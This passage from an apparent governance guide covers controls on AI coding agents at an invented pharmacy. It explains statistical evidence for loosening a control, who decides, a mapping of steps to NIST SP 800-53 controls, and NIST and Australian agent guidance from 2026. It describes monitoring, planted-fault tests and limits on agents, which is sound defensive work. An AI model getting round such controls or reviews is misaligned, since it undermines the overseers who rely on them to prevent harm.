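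Programs can detect most of these events. For example, a nightly job can compare each critical component's package list with the last one the team traced, and open a task for the owner if they differ.

### Evidence for loosening a control

A long period without accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The medical article *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, which covers the same statistical rule, warns surgeons not to assume that a technique is safe just because nothing has gone wrong yet.

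Suppose agents at the invented pharmacy make 20 payment changes a week for a year, 1,040 in all, and none does harm. The upper bound on the harmful share is 3 ÷ 1,040, or about 0.29%. If each harmful change costs £500,000, the expected loss could still be as high as about £29,000 a week. If the agents also make 100 product-page changes a week without harm, and each harmful one would cost £2,000, the same calculation gives a bound of about £115 a week. The year's results could justify sampling fewer changes to product pages, but they are little evidence that payment changes are safe. Both figures assume that someone would have noticed every harmful change.

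Better evidence for loosening a control on a critical component would be one of these:

- A redesign, such as signing the session entries, has reduced the harm, and a new trace confirms it.
- Another control stops the same failures without relying on the first, and has passed its tests with the first one switched off.
- The control has blocked only harmless work, and a trial with planted faults shows that the remaining controls catch the dangerous kind.

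Someone who doesn't benefit from faster releases should decide whether to loosen a control. The pharmacy then writes down the condition for restoring the control and loosens it for one kind of change and a fixed period. The Australian Signals Directorate likewise recommends increasing agents' access and autonomy in stages, and reducing them after failures. Tightening a control needs much less evidence, because doing so by mistake usually only causes delays.

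### NIST's controls and the 2026 guidance

An auditor may ask how these steps relate to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. US federal agencies have to use the catalogue, and many private companies choose to. The closest matches are:

| Step | SP 800-53 controls |
|---|---|
| Rank components | RA-2 Security Categorization, RA-9 Criticality Analysis |
| Trace dependencies | RA-9, CM-8 System Component Inventory |
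| Decide agents' rights | AC-5 Separation of Duties, AC-6 Least Privilege |
| Enforce limits in the repository | CM-3 Configuration Change Control, CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change |
| Enforce limits where the agent runs | SC-7 Boundary Protection, SC-39 Process Isolation |
| Protect live systems | AC-3(2) Dual Authorization, CP-9 System Backup |
| Review changes | CM-4 Impact Analyses, SA-11 Developer Testing and Evaluation |
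| Test the protections | CA-2 Control Assessments, CA-8 Penetration Testing |
| Keep logs | AU-3 Content of Audit Records, AU-9 Protection of Audit Information, AU-10 Non-repudiation |
| Watch for decay | CA-7 Continuous Monitoring, AC-2(3) Disable Accounts |
| Grant emergency access | AC-2(2) Automated Temporary and Emergency Account Management |
| Respond to incidents | IR-4 Incident Handling, IR-6 Incident Reporting |
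| Review ratings and rights | RA-3 Risk Assessment, CM-4 |

The match is inexact in places. AU-10, for example, requires evidence that a person, or a program acting for a person, took an action, so that they cannot credibly deny it. With an agent, the evidence has to connect its account to the developer who started it. In the draft NIST paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask for advice on how organisations should identify and authorise agents, so NIST had evidently not settled the question by February.

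NIST is also writing overlays, which adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of system. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists single agents and groups of agents among the proposed subjects, but shows no published overlay for either. NIST plans to release the volume on agents last and aims to finish the series in 2027, according to its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026). Until the volume on agents is released, a team has to make its own mapping, and two auditors may reasonably disagree about it.

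The October practices are more specific, but they are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They may also apply to companies that use such agents. A pharmacy can adopt the parts on shutdown, evidence and restarting without those on protecting a model's weights.

The Australian-led guidance applies more directly to ordinary companies. It is stricter than the pharmacy's policy in one respect, because it advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. On a plain reading, this rules out letting an agent propose changes to the dose-limit check, even with two human approvals. The pharmacy relies on its reviewers to make such proposals safe. If reviewers began commonly approving changes within seconds, the pharmacy should follow the stricter advice and stop letting agents propose changes to that code.
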